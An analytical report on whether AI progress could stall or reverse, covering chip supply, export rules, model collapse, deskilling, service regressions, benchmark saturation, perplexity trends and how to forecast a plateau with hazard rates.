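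DARPA abandoned its project to build a self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987. The market for Lisp machines collapsed the same year. These were expensive computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI, and perhaps 7,000 of them existed by 1988.

Losing the Lisp machines did little harm to AI, because cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough. Expert systems are closer to a case of regress, because their rules went out of date unless somebody maintained them, and a company that dismissed its AI staff could lose a working system. The self-driving project ended, but later vehicles built on research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon University. Research on neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

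People lost jobs and companies in the second AI winter, and the field probably lost years of progress. But it's hard to name an AI technique that anyone had to rediscover because of it. Universities even taught more AI. In 1991 the main American computing societies made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should study.

If investors lost confidence in AI and a new AI winter began, chips would probably improve more slowly too, because AI now takes about half of the most advanced chip production. During the AI winter of the 1980s, other customers kept paying for better computers.

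If funding collapsed, existing models would probably keep running. Their owners have already bought the chips, and if an owner went bankrupt, somebody else could buy them cheaply. Running a model is worthwhile as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity, staff and repairs. Prices might rise if companies had been selling access at a loss, and some people would then use AI less. So a collapse would more likely bring a plateau than a decline, at least until the chips wore out.

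### If no new chips arrived

Weights are useless without chips and power. A power cut stops a model only until the power returns, but losing the supply of chips would do lasting harm. Suppose that no new AI chips could be made anywhere and that the installed ones retired at a constant rate, with a mean life of five years. The computing power left after t years would be

C(t) = C(0) × e^(−t/5)

If operators couldn't buy new chips and retired their existing ones at a constant rate, with an average life of five years, the number in use would halve every 5 × ln 2 years, or about 3.5 years. After ten years, 14% would remain. The five-year life is an assumption, and operators would probably keep their chips for longer if they couldn't replace them.

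The assumption of a constant rate also matters. Computing capacity has been growing about 2.3-fold a year, so more than half of it is in chips less than a year old. If every chip lasted exactly five years, the decline would start late and then be very steep, with 72% of capacity still working after three and a half years and none after five.

Better algorithms could offset some of the loss. Under the constant rate, computing power falls by 18% a year, so algorithmic efficiency would have to grow by only 22% a year to keep effective compute from falling. If efficiency tripled every year, effective compute would still grow about 2.5-fold a year.

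But efficiency would not keep tripling with less compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues' equation for research progress gives a rough idea of how far it would slow. Set β to 1 and λ to 0.95, which matches the ratio they cite for OpenAI, and let efficiency start out growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. If experiments keep a constant share of the shrinking supply of compute, efficiency after t years is

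A(t) = 1 + 5.8 × (1 − e^(−0.19t))

times its starting level, and it can never exceed 6.8 times that level.

| Years without new chips | Computing power left | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 82% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 55% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 37% | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 14% | 5.9 | 0.8 |

In this example, better algorithms more than offset the loss of chips for nearly nine years. The result depends on the chosen values, and the example leaves out human or AI researchers who could find improvements without large experiments.

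Effective compute here describes the new models that developers could train. Existing models would not get worse, but developers would have fewer chips to run them on. With 14% of the chips, a company could serve the same number of customers only if each answer took about a seventh as much computation.

A complete end to chip supply is also an extreme case. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could stop production of the most advanced chips, but factories elsewhere could still make older kinds.

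### The American chip rule of 2026

A government can cut a company off from chips without destroying any. American rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), these companies appeared to be free to rent time on such chips in other countries, and data centres in South-East Asia grew to supply them.

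A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at the maximum output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a leading training run uses. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

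The rule may face legal questions. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Commerce Department previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity.

Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if US curbs cut off its access to foreign data centres entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). If each release brought as large an improvement as before, Moonshot's models would still improve, but at half the rate. The curbs can't take back models whose weights Moonshot has already published, and they don't reduce the world's computing power, because the data centres can rent the same chips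 to other customers. They could cause a decline for a Chinese company that could no longer rent enough chips to run its existing models.

### Training on AI output

New models can be worse than old ones if they learn from the old ones' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The models first lose rare material from the original data. Later, their output has little variety and little resemblance to that data.

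Chance alone can cause facts to be lost when one model learns from text written by another. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of a thousand, and a model writes a thousand sentences for its successor to learn from. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and in that case the successor never learns the fact and can't pass it on. With ten thousand sentences, the chance falls to about one in 22,000, so large training sets are likely to miss only the rarest material.

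Shumailov and colleagues also prove that if each generation fits a bell curve's mean and variance to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation's curve, the variance eventually shrinks to zero, though this can be slow. With 100 samples, the typical variance falls by about 1% per generation and takes about 70 generations to halve. With 1,000 samples, halving takes about 700 generations.

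One experiment tested whether language models get worse when they are trained on text written by earlier models. Researchers took a model with 125 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and trained it further on a set of real articles. They then had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. In later generations that saw none of the real text, it rose by 20 to 28 points, still well below the original 115. When each generation also received a random 10% of the real text, performance fell only slightly.

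The obvious reply is that developers don't throw their old data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, errors grew. When the researchers added the new stories to the old, errors stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment also came from AI.)

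A simple linear model shows why error grows differently when new data replace the old than when data accumulate. If new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, round i adds an amount proportional to 1/i². The total error then stays bounded however many rounds there are, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

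A bigger dataset does not by itself stop error from growing. If developers replace the old data with an equally large set made entirely by the latest model, round i adds error proportional to 1/i, and the total grows slowly without limit.

Keeping the old data doesn't prevent all harm. In an experiment with images of faces, errors still rose slowly, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much AI output can produce a worse model than training on real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, adding fresh real data in every round.

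Fresh data may become harder to get, both because developers are running out of human-written text and because website owners can refuse AI companies permission to collect their pages. Owners can do this in the site's terms of use or in a file listing what automated visitors may read. Refusals mostly affect future collection, since developers still have the copies they made earlier. Developers that respect refusals would find recent, carefully edited writing hardest to replace, because its owners have the most reason to protect it.

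A model without recent data can become less useful even though its weights stay the same. It may write code for an old version of a program, for example, or give advice based on a law that has changed. Searching the web can help, but only on sites that allow the model access.

Neither model collapse nor a shortage of fresh data is likely to make the best available model much worse. Developers test new models before release and can keep offering the old one if the new one is worse. Poor data could therefore cause a plateau, but it would cause a decline only if developers replaced a model with a worse one without noticing.

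### Skills that people stop using

People may lose skills that they hand over to AI. They may not notice while the AI works, because they can still do the job with its help. But if the AI fails or becomes unavailable, they would be worse at the job than before they started using AI. The loss of skill could also affect AI itself if engineers became less able to find faults in it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compares 795 examinations from the three months before the tool's introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without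 AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study didn't randomise doctors' exposure to AI, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the tool arrived, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have missed more. The extra patients came mainly from waiting lists, after Poland suspended its screening programme, and they may have differed from earlier patients in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

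Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, also below the 28.4% from before they had the tool, although this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, either the doctors' skills had fallen so far that the AI only partly made up for the loss, or the patients or working conditions had changed across all examinations.

A later trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps more often while they had AI. After it was gone, their rate was about the same as at the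 start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

This trial has a stronger design, because its comparison was planned in advance and each doctor served as their own control. But it can't rule out a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without, and may have paid less attention because they were used to having help. They might recover from such a lapse faster than from a lost skill.

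AI may be a bigger problem for people who have yet to learn a skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. In another trial in the review, with 968 people, participants practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. AI's effect on learning therefore seems to depend heavily on whether learners do the practice themselves. Neither trial shows the effects over a whole career.

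Undergraduate enrolment in US computer science programmes has also fallen, by more than 12% in a year and 18% in two, Business Standard reported in October 2026 in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. These figures count students in named programmes, so they leave out people who learn to program elsewhere. The decline followed years of fast growth, and the figures can't show whether AI caused it.

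Even a lasting fall in the number of graduates would shrink the workforce slowly. If careers last 40 years and the workforce is otherwise stable, new graduates replace 2.5% of it each year. With 18% fewer graduates, it would shrink by less than half a percent a year at first. The danger is greater in small specialities, such as designing the software that runs AI chips, where a few missing recruits could mean that nobody learns from the experts before they retire.

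### Models that get worse in use

Most people use AI through a company's service and can't tell which version they are getting. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version was right 84% of the time when asked whether numbers were prime, and the June version was right 51% of the time. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task.

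The main objection is that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues themselves attribute part of the fall to GPT-4 becoming less likely to reason step by step when asked. A model that answers at once may still be able to solve the problem with the right instructions. Scores on yes-or-no questions can also change a lot if a model merely starts to favour one answer.

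Two versions are also too few to show a trend. *ChatLog* (2023) instead recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals, which makes it easier to tell a lasting decline from a brief one. Whatever the cause, the change was a practical problem for users, because software that relied on GPT-4's March behaviour could stop working in June.

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models correctly complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to the wrong kind of server, including 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard the most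 likely next word.

The third fault resembles the trouble with Fogbank, the warhead material that failed because a modern process removed a useful impurity. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a known problem. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been masking a deeper, unknown fault.

Anthropic took weeks to find the three faults. Its tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different machines. The models' weights were undamaged, so the models worked as before once engineers had corrected the software. Anthropic had finished nearly all the repairs by mid-September.

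Developers can also remove an ability on purpose. Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, because it did not want to publish weights that would advance the state of the art in hacking. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions.

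Even so, K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than the model it replaced, evidently because general progress in coding added more hacking skill than Moonshot removed. Developers or governments that agreed to limit AI could aim for larger reductions, but these would be hard to apply to models with published weights. Anyone with a copy of K3.1 Pro, the right training data and enough chips can try to restore the skill Moonshot removed.

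## How soon a plateau in AI could be recognised

If AI stopped improving, people outside the leading companies would probably take four months to a year to notice. Predicting the level at which improvement will stop is even harder.

### Why early data don't show the ceiling

When a quantity on a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate has fallen by only 10%, but it has only 3.3 doublings left. Suppose the time horizon followed such a curve and at first doubled every four months. It would rise from a tenth of its ceiling to half in about 13 months, and its doubling time would by then be eight months.

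Fitting a logistic curve to past data is an unreliable way to estimate a technology's ceiling, because curves with very different ceilings fit almost equally well. Suppose a technology has just reached a tenth of its ceiling, and a forecaster has ten perfectly accurate measurements of it, spaced one initial doubling time apart. A curve with no ceiling fits them with a typical error of about 2%. A curve that levels off at three times the current level, instead of the true ten times, has a typical error of about 5%. Even when the technology has reached half its ceiling, the curve with no ceiling has a typical error of only about 12%.

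Real measurements of AI are much too rough to reveal errors of that size. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was roughly four times the bottom. A curve in which growth is nearly over and one in which it never ends would both fit data this imprecise.

A plateau also doesn't have to follow an S-curve, as the abrupt end of the rise in processor clock speeds showed.

### How long a stop could stay hidden

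Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every four months, and measurement noise hides any gap smaller than one doubling between the old trend and the latest models. One doubling is roughly the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. If the doubling time changes from four months to d months, the gap after t months is t/4 − t/d doublings. If progress stops completely, the gap is t/4.

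| What happens to growth | Months until the gap is one doubling | Months until it is two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 4 | 8 |
| Doubling takes 12 months | 6 | 12 |
| Doubling takes 7 months | 9 | 19 |
| Doubling takes 5 months | 20 | 40 |

A complete halt in progress would therefore show up in about four months, but a return to METR's original seven-month doubling would take about nine months to show up. The real delays would be longer, because companies release leading models only every few months and somebody then has to test them. Averaging over several models reduces the noise, but it doesn't reduce any error in the tasks used to test them all.

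The 2024 speed-up shows how long it can take to confirm a change in the pace of AI progress. Using data up to November 2025, Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024 on its own index and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon. Others may have spotted the change sooner, but 19 months after the earlier date, the two estimates still differed by six months.

Having few data points also makes it hard to tell a change of slope from a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in several ways and found that the data fit quite well if Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and later progress was 1.63 times as fast as before. After a jump like that, progress over the next few models can seem to stall to anyone who drew the trend line through the jump.

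The best score in the industry can mislead too, because it follows whichever company is ahead. As nostalgebraist points out, the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. The curve could likewise flatten because the leading company had slowed down, while its competitors were still improving but hadn't caught up yet.

### When the test runs out

Scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to law, levelled off while models kept improving. Understanding AI gives the best scores as 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that gives correct answers can't score much above 93%.

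If the maximum score is 93.5%, GPT-4 was 7.1 points below it in 2023 and GPT-4.1 was 3.3 points below it in 2025, so the newer model had eliminated more than half of the remaining mistakes. The gain looks like a plateau because it was less than four points.

In 2024 The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* relied partly on the MMLU benchmark, on which no model had made significant progress since early 2023. It also cited other evidence, including reports about OpenAI's Orion model. But the flat MMLU scores were weak evidence of a plateau, because they had so little room left to rise that they couldn't have shown much progress even if there had been a lot.

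Using several measures makes a plateau easier to recognise. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looks for changes of trend in four measures, including Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. A forecaster could use the same method to look for a slowdown. But harder tests are difficult to make, and METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

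### Models that the public hasn't seen

Companies often have better models than the ones they sell. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives scores for later models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, came out in November and scored 179.4. An internal model from September scored 181.8, and one from November scored 186.3.

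Unreleased models can hide a plateau. If Anthropic's internal progress had stopped in November, the company could still have released a model 6.9 points better than Fable 5.2. At the recent rate dprkay cites, about 29 points a year, customers would have seen normal progress for roughly another three months.

Holding models back or deliberately pausing development can also create a false plateau. Anthropic has announced such a pause. It postponed pretraining its next leading model from November 2026 to at least January to improve security and alignment, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If Anthropic's scores are flat for a while in 2027, the pause may be the reason. Outsiders will find it hard to tell because, as Tech Trenches points out, only Anthropic knows when pretraining was due to start or when it actually does.

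The size of training runs is also an unreliable guide to whether AI has reached a plateau. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, each took less than 10^26 calculations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Better algorithms had produced much of the improvement. Someone who tracked only the compute per run could have wrongly concluded that progress had stalled.

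### Naam's comparison with real work

Benchmark scores could also keep rising after AI had stopped becoming more useful. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with records that OpenAI and Google had published of their own staff's use of AI. It found that on real research work, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

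Naam based the benchmark-based estimates on a rule of thumb that five extra points on the Epoch index double the 80% time horizon. The estimates were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this but says his gaps are much bigger than tenfold. If the full tenfold difference applied, though, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold, which is seven or eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

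Another weakness is that the rule of thumb comes from models METR could measure, but Naam applies it to stronger ones. Suppose a new model scores 20 points above the measured range. If the horizon doubles every five points, the model's horizon is 16 times the horizon at the top of that range, but if doubling takes seven points, it is only about seven times as long.

In a passage that Ftrain reposted, Anthropic explains that METR measures what a model can do in ideal conditions, without human interaction. In everyday use, Claude stops to ask for feedback and users interrupt it. Usage records therefore show what people get from a model better than benchmarks do, but they are a poor guide to the most it could do.

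Naam's most important claim for detecting a plateau is that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. A growing gap means that benchmarks exaggerate the rate of progress, whereas a constant gap would only mean that real work lags behind benchmarks by a fixed time. But four months is short, since a four-month doubling time predicts only one doubling. OpenAI may have enough tasks to measure a gap of that size, but another half-year of data would be much more convincing. Even on Naam's figures, the horizon for real work was still growing.

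### Perplexity

OpenAI has proposed tracking progress with perplexity, which doesn't depend on a list of questions that models can finish. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* explains that it measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in text kept out of its training data. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they also call the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

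Here N is the number of tokens and p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower log-perplexity is better. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 37%, and 0.76 means that it is about 47%.

OpenAI measures its models on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. An unreleased model from November 2026 has reached 0.732.

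Cotra and Denain fitted a trend to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The fitted trend fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the ratio could be from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

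The early part of OpenAI's perplexity record shows that an apparent plateau can be false. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explained that pretraining paused because a run large enough to continue the old trend would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and because developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

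Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects first that perplexity doesn't capture reinforcement learning, which was one of those cheaper ways. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply to OpenAI. The table shows some of both companies' figures alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reports them.

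| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI use different data, so their models' losses can't be compared with each other. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

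*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". For someone looking for a plateau, falling loss is therefore more informative than flat loss. Falling loss shows that pretraining is still producing better models to build on, but finished models may be improving quickly even when loss is flat, as they did in 2024 and 2025.

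The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither the Epoch index nor METR's similar index showed a matching break. In a note that Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use long outputs. That skill affects benchmark scores but not perplexity, so progress on the two measures can speed up at different times.

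Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse, because customers don't pay for low loss. A developer could, for example, change how it ends a training run without harming the finished product. Developers would have a reason to do this only if governments or companies used loss to cap AI development, and Kaplan worries that such a cap would push developers towards riskier reinforcement learning. Under a cap, published loss could level off while models kept becoming more capable.

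Even an honestly reported loss can flatten and wrongly suggest a plateau, because no model can predict text perfectly. Some of what people write is unpredictable, and OpenAI doesn't know how much. If the lowest possible log-perplexity were 0.6 (an invented figure), a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error. If the minimum were 0.4, the same fall would remove a quarter. OpenAI expects progress to look slower near this minimum even though each small gain brings a larger increase in ability. The perplexity curve will therefore eventually flatten, as MMLU scores did, but unlike MMLU's maximum score, its limit isn't known.

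The measurements are also uncertain. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and writes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact. Microsoft avoided the token problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokens, and reported 0.819. Other companies could instead report bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the length of the text and so doesn't depend on how a model splits it.

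### Evidence that would indicate a real plateau

Because each measure can flatten for its own reasons, a forecaster should look for several things at once:

- The best models from at least three leading companies, each compared with its own predecessors, show no clear gain for about a year. A four-month doubling time would have predicted three doublings by then, too many for noise to hide.
- The flat results include tests on which models still fail often, so saturation can't explain them.
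- Pretraining loss has levelled off, and further reinforcement learning and longer reasoning no longer raise scores either.
- Unreleased models show the same pattern, according to company data or outside evaluators with access to them.
- Success on real work, recorded the same way throughout, has stopped improving.
- Companies were still trying to build better models, with at least as much compute as before. Otherwise a shortage or a deliberate pause may be the cause, and progress could resume when it ends.

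By early December 2026 the evidence suggested that AI had not reached a plateau. Loss was falling at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's unreleased models were well ahead of its public ones. The best evidence for a slowdown came from Naam, but it covered only a few months at one company.

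## How to include plateaus and declines in a forecast

AI could still reach a plateau by 2030, so a forecast for that year should give a plateau some probability. Some published forecasts give it a small probability, some describe it without giving a probability, and others leave it out.

### How current forecasts treat a plateau

In a paper for the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030. They call all four plausible and assign no probabilities, although the experts they consulted mostly expected something between slower and continued progress. For each scenario, they extrapolated the time horizon from evidence available in October 2025.

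| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Software tasks AI completes half the time in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | It levels off at double its 2025 length | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | It keeps doubling at the old rate | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Over a month |

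(The paper seems to count a day as 24 hours, because seven-month doublings from about two hours would give 24 such days by mid-2030.)

The "progress stalls" figure in the OECD paper was out of date before the paper appeared. Claude Opus 4.5 passed four hours in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month of publication. The AI in that scenario can do some university-level mathematics, whereas 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's best internal model had solved more than 100 open problems by September 2026. If AI stopped improving today, it would still be well above the level the scenario describes.

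The other scenarios have shifted too. Even if the time horizon doubled only every ten months, it would grow from 16 hours in April 2026 to 24 days by mid-2030. Doublings have recently taken about four months, so the "progress continues" scenario now describes a sharp slowdown, at least in software.

The "progress stalls" description may still partly hold for work that needs judgement. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but the results suggest that AI could be far past the OECD's stall level in software and much closer to it elsewhere.

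In June 2026, Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which groups five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. None of them is a plateau. Two have the same slow progress but differ in how widely people adopt AI, so one brings much more disruption than the other. Estimating how likely each scenario is was outside the project's scope. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, because officials are meant to test policies against them.

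*Preparing for the Age of AI*, by the appliedAI Institute in Germany (last updated in August 2026), puts the chance of a plateau over the next 36 months at 5%, continued progress at 50% and faster progress at 45%. The institute says its three projections cover every possibility, but progress at half the recent pace doesn't clearly fit any of them. The institute also calls the plateau the generally accepted lower boundary, which excludes a decline.

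The 80,000 Hours article gives roughly a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects will arrive in the next few years, a 30% chance that it will arrive later but before 2036, and a 30% chance to everything else. These figures describe when AI will reach a certain level, so a plateau is included in the last 30% and has no separate probability. They also assume no major pause. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance of such a pause, and that it would rule out transformative effects in the next few years, would lower the 40% to 32%.

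In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, said 2047. A date of 2050 is equally consistent with slow, steady progress and with fast progress until 2030 followed by a long plateau before the last step. A company planning for 2032 would want to know which to expect.

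None of these forecasts gives separate probabilities for a slowdown, a plateau and a decline. A forecaster can produce them in five steps.

### 1. Define the quantity and the date

"AI progress" is too vague to forecast, because different measures of the same models give different answers. In September 2026 the best models had a time horizon of over 16 hours at 50% success but about three hours at 80%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. The agents also succeeded more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25%).

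These real-work figures are improving quickly too. In March OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they succeeded on 35% of tasks twice as long, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

A forecast might ask, "How many times will the 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks double between December 2026 and December 2030?" Counting doublings avoids some of the uncertainty about how long the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data allowing for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, a little over one doubling. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, a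 possible bias that remains untested.

Equal numbers of doublings may not represent equal progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024. A trend fitted to those years may exaggerate how fast AI was improving, so forecasters should check that their results don't depend on that period.

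### 2. Forecast inputs separately from what they yield

Progress could slow because compute and other inputs grow more slowly, or because the same growth in inputs brings smaller gains in capability. There is better evidence on inputs than on the gains they will bring, since analysts can count chip factories and power stations. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2030 training runs could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's did, and that power supplies would then start to limit them.

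A forecaster might put the chance that inputs keep growing fast enough until the end of 2030 at 70%. If they do, the chance that they go on producing the same gains might be 85%. The chance that the recent pace continues is then 0.7 × 0.85, or about 60%. (Both numbers are invented.)

The 85% has to be conditional on inputs continuing to grow, because disappointing models would soon discourage the investors who pay for compute. Estimating the two risks separately and multiplying the results as if they were independent would count some failures twice.

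### 3. Set a hazard rate for the end of the trend

A hazard rate is the chance that a trend ends in the next year if it hasn't ended already. If the hazard rate is h every year, the chance that the trend ends within t years is

1 − (1 − h)^t

With a hazard rate of 10% a year, the trend has about a 66% chance (0.9^4) of surviving four years and a 34% chance of breaking. The chance of a break is 19% at a hazard rate of 5% and 59% at 20%.

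A forecaster should start with the rate of breaks in comparable technologies. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model can't provide this rate, but dividing the number of breaks by the years observed gives a crude estimate. Processor clock speeds rose for 34 years before they levelled off. Computing power per chip, which Hobbs and colleagues use as their example of continued progress, doubled about every two years for five decades. Together, these technologies had one break in 84 years, or 1.2% a year, which implies a less than 5% chance of a break in four years.

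Counting by doublings gives a much higher figure. Clock speeds doubled about 12 times before they levelled off, and computing power doubled about 25 times in five decades. That is one break in 37 doublings, or 2.7% per doubling. At its recent pace, the time horizon would double 12 times in four years, so the chance of a break in that period would be 28%.

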